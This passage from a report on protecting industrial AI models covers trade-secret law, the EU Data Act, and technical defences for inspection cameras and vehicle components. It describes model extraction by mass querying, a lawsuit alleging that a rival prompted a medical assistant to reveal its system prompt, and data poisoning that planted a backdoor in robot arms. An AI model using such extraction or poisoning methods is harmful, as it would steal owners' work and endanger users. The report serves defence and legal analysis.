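| Trade secret | Weights, training data, labels, process know-how, unpublished code | Independent development and lawful study of the product |
| Copyright | Training scripts, camera software, manuals | What the software does, and probably the weights |
| Patent | A published method, such as a new way of lighting castings to reveal cracks | Anything the maker keeps secret |
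| Contract | Whatever the parties agree, such as a ban on training models on the camera's verdicts | People who never agreed to it |

Copyright protects what a human author has expressed. Programmers write the training script, but an algorithm calculates the weights, so the weights probably have no author in the legal sense. Even if they did, the maker of a surrogate copies only the original's answers, and a verdict such as "defective" is too short to be protected by copyright. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) raises the same problem for language models, arguing that if nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, training a rival on them may not infringe copyright.

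A patent lasts up to 20 years and applies even to a rival that develops the same method independently. In return, the owner has to publish the method. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* notes that patents tend to suit inventions that others can work out by studying the product. A patent on the lighting method could make sense, because anyone who opens the camera can see the lamps. Weights are a poor candidate for a patent because each retraining changes them.

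### The elements of a trade-secret claim

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) and the US trade-secret statute, reproduced by the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO, protect trade secrets under similar conditions. The information must be secret, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The holder must then show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it improperly.

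**Secrecy.** Under the EU directive, information is secret if it isn't generally known or readily available to people who normally deal with such information. A collection can be secret even if its parts are known. Each foundry knows its own castings, for example, but only the camera maker has 300,000 labelled photographs from many foundries. The directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in their normal work, so an engineer who leaves can use a general understanding of how to light metal, but not a copied list of the thresholds for each alloy.

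**The model must be valuable because it is secret.** The invented inspection company's estimate that it would lose 1.5 million euros to a competitor with the same model is better evidence of this than development cost, which isn't proof on its own. Both laws also accept potential value, so the model doesn't have to be on sale yet.

The threat model can serve as evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. A dated version shows that the company knew which assets were secret, who could reach them and why it chose its protections. The law does not demand perfect protection. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit accepted the precautions of a company that had encrypted its database and licensed its software, although one licensee had not signed a licence until years after the theft and an employee had fallen for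 a misleading email. The judges thought that the company perhaps should have used a second authentication factor, but they did not consider its trust unreasonable.

A threat model can also be used against the company that wrote it. If it rates an unencrypted weights file as a high risk and the company ignores it for two years, a rival's lawyers can quote the rating. They could also quote a vehicle risk analysis that rates model theft as "negligible". The company should therefore record why it accepts a risk. In the earlier example, protecting the weights cost 15,000 euros a year more than it saved, which is at least an argument that leaving them as they were was reasonable.

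Confidentiality agreements with US employees and contractors must also say that the worker may disclose secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Under the US statute, an employer that omits this notice can't recover its legal fees or extra damages for wilful theft from that worker.

Bribery, unauthorised copying and breach of a duty of secrecy all count as **improper taking**, so the files that engineers took from Valeo and Google clearly meet this requirement. Liability can also extend to a company that receives stolen weights if it knew, or should have known, where they came from. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the law cannot protect ownership of a leaked model. Protection ends if the leak makes the model generally known in the trade, but a copy on one competitor's server doesn't have that effect.

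### Is it improper to open a purchased machine?

In both the EU and the United States, people may generally study a product they have lawfully acquired. The EU directive expressly allows them to observe, disassemble and test it, unless they have a legally valid duty not to. The US statute excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. *The Economic Espionage Act* (2017), an American Bar Association handbook, describes the practice as uniformly accepted, even when the product contains trade secrets.

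A competitor that buys an inspection camera from a dealer and reads out the model's weights therefore has a good defence. The camera's maker can weaken that defence with a contract that forbids reverse engineering, but the contract binds only those who accept it, and a second-hand buyer may not have done so. The Berlin students who attacked Tesla's computer, for example, had bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer. A maker that rents out its cameras instead of selling them has more control, because every lawful user needs an agreement with it and has to return the device.

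Other laws may also limit what a contract can forbid, as the EU trade secrets directive notes. For example, the EU's 2009 software directive lets lawful users observe and test how a program works, and voids contract terms that take away this right. It is unclear how far that right extends to model weights. In the United States, reverse engineering a model in breach of contract may not be trade-secret theft, because the statute's exclusion for reverse engineering doesn't mention contracts.

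Encrypting a model may give its owner another legal claim, because US law separately restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. A camera maker that encrypts its software and weights together could rely on the copyright in the software, even if the weights have none.

Selling a product does not automatically end trade secret protection for what is inside it. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) notes that source code can remain a trade secret after the company distributes the compiled version, which people can run but not easily read. By the same reasoning, weights that three engineers need four months to extract are probably still secret, while weights in an ordinary file may not be. But if a buyer lawfully extracts the weights and publishes them, they are no longer secret, and the maker may have nobody to sue.

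### Is mass querying different?

The best argument for treating model extraction as theft comes from the Compulife case, which involved no trained model. Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices. It also runs a website that gives anyone quotes from an encrypted database of insurance rates. Competitors used a program to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, then displayed them on their own sites.

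In an earlier appeal in 2020, the court said that requesting quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper, but that using a bot to collect more data than would otherwise be feasible might well be, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets* (2020). A method can be improper even if no other law forbids it, and the judges compared the use of a bot with an older case about photographing a secret chemical process from an aeroplane.

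In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the finding of theft, ruling that the whole database could be secret even though each quote was public and Compulife had set no limit on the number of requests. The competitors had to pay $184,226 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. Compulife's copyright claim had been less successful. The competitors had copied 84 per cent of the code, but only 27 of the 347 lines that the trial court considered protectable. The appeals court sent that claim back because the trial judge had not considered whether the arrangement of the code as a whole was protectable.

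The ruling only partly helps a model's owner. Besides sending many requests, the competitors had lied to get access to the software and copied its code to make the collection work. They also took pieces of the secret itself, since each quote came from the database. Someone who queries an inspection camera receives the model's verdicts, not its weights, and can argue that training a surrogate on those verdicts is lawful reverse engineering.

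The owner's case is strongest against a rival that poses as a customer of the maintenance service and sends it millions of artificial readings. It is much weaker against a foundry that saves the verdicts on its own castings, because the foundry uses the camera as its maker intended. A contract term that forbids training a competing model on the verdicts would help the owner more against the foundry than the Compulife ruling would. In Europe, a court would have to decide whether the querying was contrary to "honest commercial practices", which the EU directive does not define.

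### How newer cases ended

In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical in a case that seemed likely to produce a ruling closer to this question. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen medical credentials to enter the service and then prompted it to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern its answers. Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works* reports that the complaint described dozens of such attempts.

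Pathway replied that prompting a public interface was lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. Gershenson and Pope consider it a difficult question whether a system's instructions are still secret if anyone can extract them with the right prompt, because a court might find them readily ascertainable. The alleged use of false credentials would have helped OpenEvidence, because US law counts misrepresentation as an improper means.

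No court settled the question in that case. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It kept the right to raise the allegations again. Within weeks it agreed to settle a third suit, which accused Veracity Health of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). It also settled with Doximity (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). Even a ruling for OpenEvidence would have concerned the theft of a written text, which is easier to recognise in a rival's product than the behaviour of a copied model.

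Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend it again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she found that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A manufacturer that sues a rival over a departed engineer therefore needs evidence of what the rival itself did, as well as proof that the engineer copied files.

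Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points to another obstacle xAI would have faced, the difficulty of proving that OpenAI had used the secrets. Stolen training data leaves no readable trace in the millions of weights it helps adjust. Circumstantial evidence can be enough to get a case to a jury, as it was in Valeo, and a watermark in a model's answers might provide more direct proof.

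### What customers can demand under the EU Data Act

A maker can also lose control of data without any theft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, has applied since September 2025. It gives users of connected machines a right to the data their use generates and to have it sent to another company. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Data Act a stepping stone for a new data economy* (2023) explains that the act covers product data, which the manufacturer designed to be retrievable, and related service data, which records users' actions and events connected with the product.

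For a maintenance service that monitors presses, the rules would probably work out as follows.

| Data | Can the customer demand it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pressure, current and temperature readings | Yes, if the maker can readily obtain them | Its use of the machine generated them |
| A log of when its operators stopped the press | Yes, on the same condition | The log records users' actions |
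| A prediction that a pump will fail within a week | Generally no | The maker's model derived it from the readings |
| Weights and training code | No | Use of the machine did not generate them |
| Other customers' readings | No | The right covers only the customer's own machines |

The exclusion of derived data protects the model's outputs as well as the model. It applies to information produced through additional investment, particularly by complex proprietary algorithms, unless the parties agree otherwise. But the maker needs a contract with the customer to use the raw readings, even non-personal ones, so a company that trains its model on them should check that its contracts allow this.

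The text of the act on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website bars customers from using the data they obtain to develop a competing connected product, or passing it on for that purpose. A rival press maker therefore can't use a customer's request to get data for designing its own press. The ban doesn't cover competing services, so if forty customers each send their readings to a rival maintenance company, it can train its own model on them. The rival would still lack the first company's labels and know-how, which may now be worth more than the readings.

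If the readings reveal a trade secret, the maker can first require safeguards such as a confidentiality agreement. Refusing to share the readings is much harder to justify. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the maker must currently show, case by case and in exceptional circumstances, that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage despite all possible safeguards. It must also notify the national authority. ADVANT Nctm's *Trade Secrets and the Digital Omnibus* warns that companies that have not documented the value of their secrets will have no arguments when they need them. A threat model that values each asset would help document that value.

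The European Commission has proposed also allowing refusal when there is a high risk that companies in countries with weaker protection will obtain the secret. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a draft that would also drop the requirement of exceptional circumstances and change "highly likely" to "likely". But according to the Council's note, the Commission left the substance of the existing test unchanged, so the lower threshold may come from a later draft. According to the industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Council postponed its decision at the end of June 2026 because Germany and seven other countries wanted more time.

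### What is a claim worth against a copier abroad?

Under the EU directive, a maker whose rival is based outside the EU can ask a court to order the seizure of imported goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. The maker needs evidence that it held the secret and that someone took or used it unlawfully. If it obtains an interim order, it must start a full lawsuit promptly, in some cases within 31 days. The remedy does not cover a clone that stays outside the EU.

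The US statute applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. Copying AMSC's code from a computer in Wisconsin was such an act. A rival that buys a camera in its own country, copies the model there and sells only at home is unlikely to meet either condition.

US courts can award the owner's losses plus any further gain to the thief, or a reasonable royalty instead. For wilful and malicious theft, they can add as much as twice that amount. If the inspection company proved a loss of 1.5 million euros, the total could reach 4.5 million. But such awards may not survive an appeal. Law360's *The Biggest Trade Secret Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that a court overturned the insulin-pump maker Insulet's victory.

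The value of a claim before any theft has happened also depends on the chance of discovering the copy:

expected recovery = chance of discovery × (chance of winning × share collected × damages − legal costs)

Suppose the inspection company has a 50 per cent chance of discovering that a foreign rival copied its model and a 40 per cent chance of winning the lawsuit. If it wins, it expects to collect half of the 1.5 million euros in damages, or 750,000 euros. It expects to spend 200,000 euros on lawyers whether it wins or loses. Its expected recovery is 0.5 × (0.4 × 750,000 − 200,000) = 50,000 euros, or about 3 per cent of its loss. With a 5 per cent yearly probability of theft, the right to sue lowers its expected annual loss from 75,000 to 72,500 euros.

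The law may save the company more by deterring thieves. In the earlier example of a rival that bribes an engineer, doubling the chance of paying damages made the theft unprofitable. That works only if the rival has sales or property that a court can reach.

Time limits further reduce the value of a claim when a copy stays hidden. US owners have three years to sue from when they discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. EU countries set their own limits, up to six years, and decide when the period starts. A camera maker that regularly checks competing products is more likely to find a copy while it can still sue.

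## Which defences should come first?

Suing a foreign copier would recover only about 3 per cent of the invented inspection company's loss, so the company has to prevent most of the damage itself. The best time to do this is during design, because a design choice can remove a threat that would otherwise need a control for as long as the product is in use.

### Design choices that remove a threat

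If the maker keeps the model on its own servers instead of in the camera, a thief can't extract it from the device. The thief has to break into the servers or copy the model by querying it, and the maker sees every query. According to *TinyMLOps*, central processing also makes it easier to notice when inputs start to differ from the training data.

Running the model on the maker's servers adds delay and makes the product depend on a connection. A foundry that checks ten million castings a year around the clock has about three seconds for each, so it can wait 100 milliseconds for a reply. A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 3.6 metres in that time and may have no signal, so driver assistance has to run in the car. Outages are the bigger problem for the foundry, because an hour without a connection would hold up more than 1,100 castings. The foundry would also have to send photographs of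 its customers' unreleased parts to the camera maker.

The maker could also run a small model on the camera that decides the clear cases and sends only doubtful castings to a larger model on the server. If 3 per cent were doubtful, inspectors would have to judge only about 34 castings an hour during an outage. A thief who opened the camera would get the small model, but not the larger one that recognises rare cracks, which are the most expensive examples to collect.

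Showing less detail makes each query less useful to someone copying the model, but a rival with suitable images can still make a faithful copy from labels alone. Showing only labels also makes the product less useful, since inspectors rely on scores to decide which castings to check again. Replacing the scores with three bands ("sound", "check by hand" and "defective") would keep most of their benefit to inspectors. A maintenance service can hide less, because a technician needs to know which part to order.

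Training a separate model for each customer prevents one customer's data from leaking to another through a shared model, and stops one customer's false records from spoiling everyone's predictions. But each model then has fewer examples of rare faults to train on. If ten foundries each have 30 photographs of a particular crack, a shared model can train on all 300, while a separate model has only 30. The maker also has to validate ten models instead of one. As a compromise, the maker can train a shared model on data that customers have agreed to pool, then adapt it to each plant with data that no other customer's model uses.

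Frequent retraining makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner, but it rarely pays as a security measure. In the earlier example, limiting a copy's useful life to six months reduced the loss from theft by 1.0 million euros. At a 5 per cent yearly probability of theft, that reduction is worth 50,000 euros a year, while the computing and validation for two rounds of retraining would cost 360,000 euros. Each round also gives an attacker another chance to insert false data. The company should therefore retrain when castings change or accuracy falls, and treat the shorter life of a stolen copy as a side benefit.

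### Limiting and detecting queries

A query limit caps how many inputs each customer can submit. A customer of the maintenance service whose 20 machines each send one reading an hour needs 480 queries a day. With a limit of 500, an attacker using that account would need 90 days to collect 45,000 answers. The limit has almost no effect on an honest customer, as long as the maker raises it when the customer adds machines. However, it doesn't prevent extraction, because a thousand well-chosen queries can produce a fairly good copy. Limits also offer little protection for an offline camera that the buyer holds.

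Detection systems look for queries that differ from normal use. Some analyse the distribution of a customer's inputs, while others estimate how much each answer reveals about the model. *HODA* compares how difficult a customer's inputs and normal inputs are for the model, and reports a high success rate in detecting three known attacks after only 100 queries. A manufacturer would need to test this on its own customers, because a plant that has just installed new machines may also send unusual readings.

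Both controls depend on knowing which queries come from the same source. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its queries with unrelated customer requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. A maintenance service with forty known customers can avoid much of this problem by tying each account to a contract and to registered machines.

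In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate measures to US AI companies:

- **Detect suspicious use.** Companies should look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once and subscriptions with unusually heavy use.
- **Alter responses.** Companies should subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
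- **Share intelligence.** Model developers, cloud platforms and resellers should compare what they see, because each may see only part of a campaign.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory also calls for rate limits, access controls and attack exercises. The altered responses given to suspected copiers might contain less reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning or a different style. The agencies advise against telling the suspected copiers, who could then find a way around the change. SecureWorld points out that a company could mistake a heavy user for a copier, and that competing companies have no established way to share information about suspected copiers.

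Altering responses to hinder model copying is a poor fit for industrial products. A chatbot can rephrase a correct answer, but a warning about a bearing has little wording to change. If the manufacturer gave less accurate warnings to a customer it wrongly suspected of copying, that customer's machine could fail. The manufacturer can round its confidence scores, which *TinyMLOps* lists as the simplest way to disrupt a copier's training, but it should not alter the warning itself. If it suspects copying, it can slow the account's queries or call the customer.

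### Protecting the weights

Access control limits who can open a file and records who did. RAND's study of weight theft recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. At the inspection company, engineers could train and test on a server without being able to download the model, and a second person could approve any export. These steps take some time and cause some annoyance. Access control is known to be weak against staff who have permission, like the engineer who copied Google's files.

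Encryption makes the weights unreadable without a key. Intel's OpenVINO toolkit and Apple's Core ML both support encrypted models, so a manufacturer does not have to develop its own method. The device has to decrypt the model before using it, which takes some computing power and leaves readable weights in memory. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular mobile apps and found that 41 per cent of those containing models did not protect them. The researchers could still extract the models from 66 per cent of the apps that did. The study did not cover industrial cameras, but they too put the encrypted file and the means of decrypting it in the user's hands.

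Protected hardware addresses this by decrypting or running the model in an isolated part of the chip. *TinyMLOps* reports that one such system roughly doubled the computing needed to run modern image classifiers. At that rate, a model that takes 20 milliseconds per image would take 40. The delay would hardly matter at the foundry, but a driver-assistance camera processing 30 images a second has only 33 milliseconds for each. The figure is from 2022 or earlier and applies to one type of Intel processor, so a maker needs to measure the delay on its own chip. Running only part of the model in the protected area is faster but leaves the rest exposed.

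Tesla's newer Autopilot computer decrypts weights only inside protected memory, yet the Berlin researchers could extract the key that encrypts them. Protected hardware therefore makes theft harder but doesn't rule it out. Its total cost also depends on production volume. If the inspection company's yearly sales came from 800 cameras at 50,000 euros each, spending 60,000 euros a year on protection would add 75 euros to each camera. At 75 euros per camera, a supplier of a million vehicle cameras would pay 75 million euros, so it needs a chip that includes the protection as standard.

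### Proving that a copy is stolen

A watermark is a hidden feature that the maker adds to a model during training to prove ownership later. A static watermark is stored in the weights, so the maker has to obtain the suspected copy's weights to read it. A dynamic watermark consists of unusual answers to secret test inputs, so the maker can check for it by querying a rival's product.

Suppose the inspection company trains its model to give the wrong verdict on 20 unusual images. An unrelated model with an independent 5 per cent chance of making each mistake would have about a one in 90 million chance of making at least ten of them. Independence is doubtful, because the same unusual image may confuse many models. The company should therefore test the images on unrelated models before relying on the images in court.

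According to *TinyMLOps*, watermarks don't slow the finished model or use more memory. The maker can put a different watermark in each customer's version to identify the source of a leak, but then has to keep track of all the versions. Later changes to a stolen model can weaken the watermark, and the maker may never find a copy that a thief uses privately. A dynamic watermark is also technically a backdoor, so a vehicle supplier would have to show that the watermark's secret inputs can't occur on the road. This is a good reason to prefer a static watermark in vehicles.

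A fingerprint serves the same purpose without changing the model. The maker collects inputs on which its model makes unusual mistakes and checks whether a suspected copy makes them too. A model running unmodified stolen weights would repeat every mistake. A surrogate is harder to identify because it may repeat few of the original's mistakes, like the best copy made by Oliynyk and colleagues. *TinyMLOps* likewise says watermarking does not protect against copying by queries.

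Being able to prove that a model was stolen has a modest financial value. If a watermark raised both the chance of discovering a foreign copy and the chance of winning the lawsuit to 80 per cent, the inspection company's expected recovery from a theft would rise from 50,000 to 320,000 euros. At a 5 per cent yearly probability of theft, that increase is worth 13,500 euros a year, not counting any deterrent effect.

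### Protecting the training data

The simplest protection is data minimisation, which means keeping less data. A camera maker can crop photographs to the casting, remove order numbers and delete images it no longer needs. A thief then finds less on the server, and the model can't leak details that weren't in its training data. The drawback is that the maker may have deleted images it later needs to train the model on a new type of defect.

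Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. In the usual method, the training algorithm caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible models *S*:

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

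A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. Most practical versions add a tiny allowance to the right-hand side. The definition also limits membership inference, because an attack with a false-alarm rate of *a* can't have a detection rate above e^*ε* × *a*, plus that allowance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit is 0.27 per cent for *ε* = 1 and 5.5 per cent for *ε* = 4. For *ε* = 8 the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it sets no limit at that rate, although real attacks may still do badly.

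The noise reduces accuracy. De, Berrada and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that a model trained with *ε* = 8 to sort small photographs into ten classes was 81.4 per cent accurate, while ordinary training gives more than 95 per cent. The loss was much smaller when they started from a model pretrained on other images. An inspection camera that missed many more cracks would be worthless, so its maker should start from a public model and measure how much the trained model leaks before adding noise.

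The guarantee also normally covers a single record rather than all of a customer's records. In the electricity study by Johansson and colleagues, protecting one stretch of readings would have done little to hide a customer that contributed almost 15,000 stretches. The maker can instead cap each customer's influence, but with only twenty customers, the noise needed to hide one would probably make the model useless.

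### Preventing and limiting manipulation

A signed update comes with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The device checks the code and rejects an update that someone has changed on the way. The signature usually takes up less than a kilobyte, so most of the work is guarding the key and organising approvals. A signature proves who approved the update, but not that the model in it is sound. If false data corrupted the model during training, the maker will sign and distribute the corrupted model. An insider with signing rights can also release a corrupted model on purpose, so the maker should require two people to approve each release.

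Data provenance means recording where each training record came from, who labelled it and who changed it. The maker can then check contributors against each other, limit how much any one of them supplies and remove a suspect's records. In the Lightsource example, the maker would have to track the origin of the labels as well as the signed sensor readings. Limiting each contributor's share gives only partial protection, because five altered recordings out of fifty were enough to plant a backdoor in the robot arms. Before each release, the maker should also test the new model on trusted examples that no customer supplied. This test catches general damage but can miss a backdoor if the examples don't include its trigger.

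Independent safety limits work even if the model is wrong. A separate controller can cap a robot's speed, or stop a press when a second sensor's reading conflicts with the model's output. These limits don't prevent every kind of harm. The robot arm that dropped a screw stayed within its safe speed and force. For castings, the independent check is to X-ray a random sample. In the earlier example, increasing the sample from 200 to 400 castings a year would raise the chance of catching at least one disguised casting from 87 to 98 per cent.

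Some makers also need to know that a customer hasn't replaced the model on a device, for example when they bill by the number of castings the camera counts. The device can produce a mathematical proof that the original model calculated the result. *TinyMLOps* reports that such proofs added about 5 per cent to the running time of small models for handwritten digits and speech, but still required an extremely large amount of computation for large models. The proof doesn't show that the result was correct or that the camera was pointed at a real casting.

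### What companies have in place

Most of the evidence about existing protection is old or comes from other industries. Most organisations in the 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues lacked the tools to secure their models. Many practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues did not let third parties query their models, but security may not have been the reason, since many models are only for internal use. The closest example from manufacturing is Tesla's newer Autopilot computer, which encrypted its model weights but left the key exposed.

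Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gaps exist partly because companies have to choose among many defences of different strengths, and stronger protection often makes the model less accurate or less convenient. *TinyMLOps* adds that developers may lack the time or background to implement protection themselves. A medium-sized machine builder should therefore favour controls that its cloud provider or chip supplier already offers.

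### An order for three products

The table ranks the controls for three products. It assumes that the maintenance service has a few dozen known customers, that the inspection camera works offline and that the vehicle component can influence steering or braking.

| Priority | Cloud maintenance service | Inspection camera in a customer's plant | Mass-produced vehicle component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access control on servers and customer accounts | Signed updates and a well-guarded signing key | Independent safety limits |
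| 2 | Data provenance and tests before each release | Access control on the developers' servers | Signed updates, with keys in protected hardware |
| 3 | Minimised data and, for competing customers, separate models | Random checks of accepted castings | Data provenance and tests with manipulated inputs |
| 4 | Query limits and detection | Encrypted weights and plain verdicts | Encrypted weights in protected hardware |
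| Last | Watermarks | Query detection | Query detection |
| What would change the order | Anyone can open an account | One customer brings in most of the margin | The component can't affect driving |

Access control comes first for the maintenance service because an intruder on its servers could take the model, the customers' data and the signing keys together. Data provenance comes second because the service keeps learning from data that customers and contractors supply. Query limits can wait as long as the maker knows all its customers. If anyone could open an account, as with the services that the Chinese companies allegedly copied, query limits and detection would come second.

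For the inspection camera, the earlier estimates of what each control saves determine the order. Securing updates was clearly worthwhile, but protecting the weights cost more than it saved. Protecting the weights would come before securing updates if a theft cost the company more than about 4.7 million euros. That could happen if one customer brought in 60 per cent of the margin and might copy the model, because the loss would then be 9 million. Plain verdicts cost so little that the company can introduce them at once, wherever they rank in the table.

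For the vehicle component, safety comes first regardless of expected annual loss, because an accident would injure people outside the company. Protected hardware ranks higher than it does for the camera because it guards the update keys as well as the weights, and because anyone can buy the component. If the component only switched on the wipers, an accident would be much less likely and protecting the weights could move up to second place. Protecting the weights should also move up if someone publishes a working method for reading them out of the component.

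### Duties that apply whatever the ranking

A company can't drop a control that the law requires just because it ranks low. The main EU dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 11 December 2027 | The other main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
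| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products with a data connection, including a networked inspection camera and any remote processing by the maker that the camera needs to function. It doesn't cover vehicle components that fall under the EU's type-approval rules. Under those rules, UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers.

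Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the act's technical annex, which requires products to have security appropriate to their risks, secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. A maker therefore needs a risk assessment anyway, and the threat model can supply much of it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the inspection company, the maximum fine is ten times the estimated loss from model theft.

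The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty already applies, including to products that went on sale before the Act's main application date, as the title of Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026) indicates. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

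An intruder who reached the update servers would probably trigger this duty. A buyer who opened their own camera to copy the weights might not, because the act defines active exploitation as use of a flaw without the system owner's permission. Copying a model through ordinary queries may involve no vulnerability. Makers will therefore report few cases of model theft under this duty, but they will have to prepare for attacks on their updates.

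Article 15 of the AI Act requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only of high-risk systems, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A camera that only sorts castings is probably not high-risk, but one that stops a press when it detects a hand could be. In 2026 the European Union postponed the dates from which these requirements apply because standards and national authorities were not ready.

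The 2026 amendment also removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicles are likewise subject mainly to their own legislation. For systems still covered by Article 15, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them.

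Makers can keep selling a type of high-risk system that was on the market before its deadline, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A maker that retrains its model every few months will have to work out whether a new version changes the design significantly.

Standards could make these duties clearer, but most are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives makers of high-risk systems a legal presumption of compliance. That standard covers quality management, and the rest are still in development.

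Manufacturers can use ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). The European standards body ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January 2026, saying it covers the whole life of an AI system and risks such as data poisoning. The standard builds on an ETSI specification. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes that specification's 13 principles, which are divided into 72 more detailed ones and run from secure design to the end of the product's life. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* mentions evaluating threats and identifying, tracking and protecting assets, which are the first steps of a threat model.

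The ETSI standard is voluntary. The entry for its Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation, so following the standard doesn't give a manufacturer a legal presumption of compliance with Article 15. Manufacturers can still use it as a checklist and as evidence of reasonable steps in a trade-secret case, and customers can write it into their contracts.
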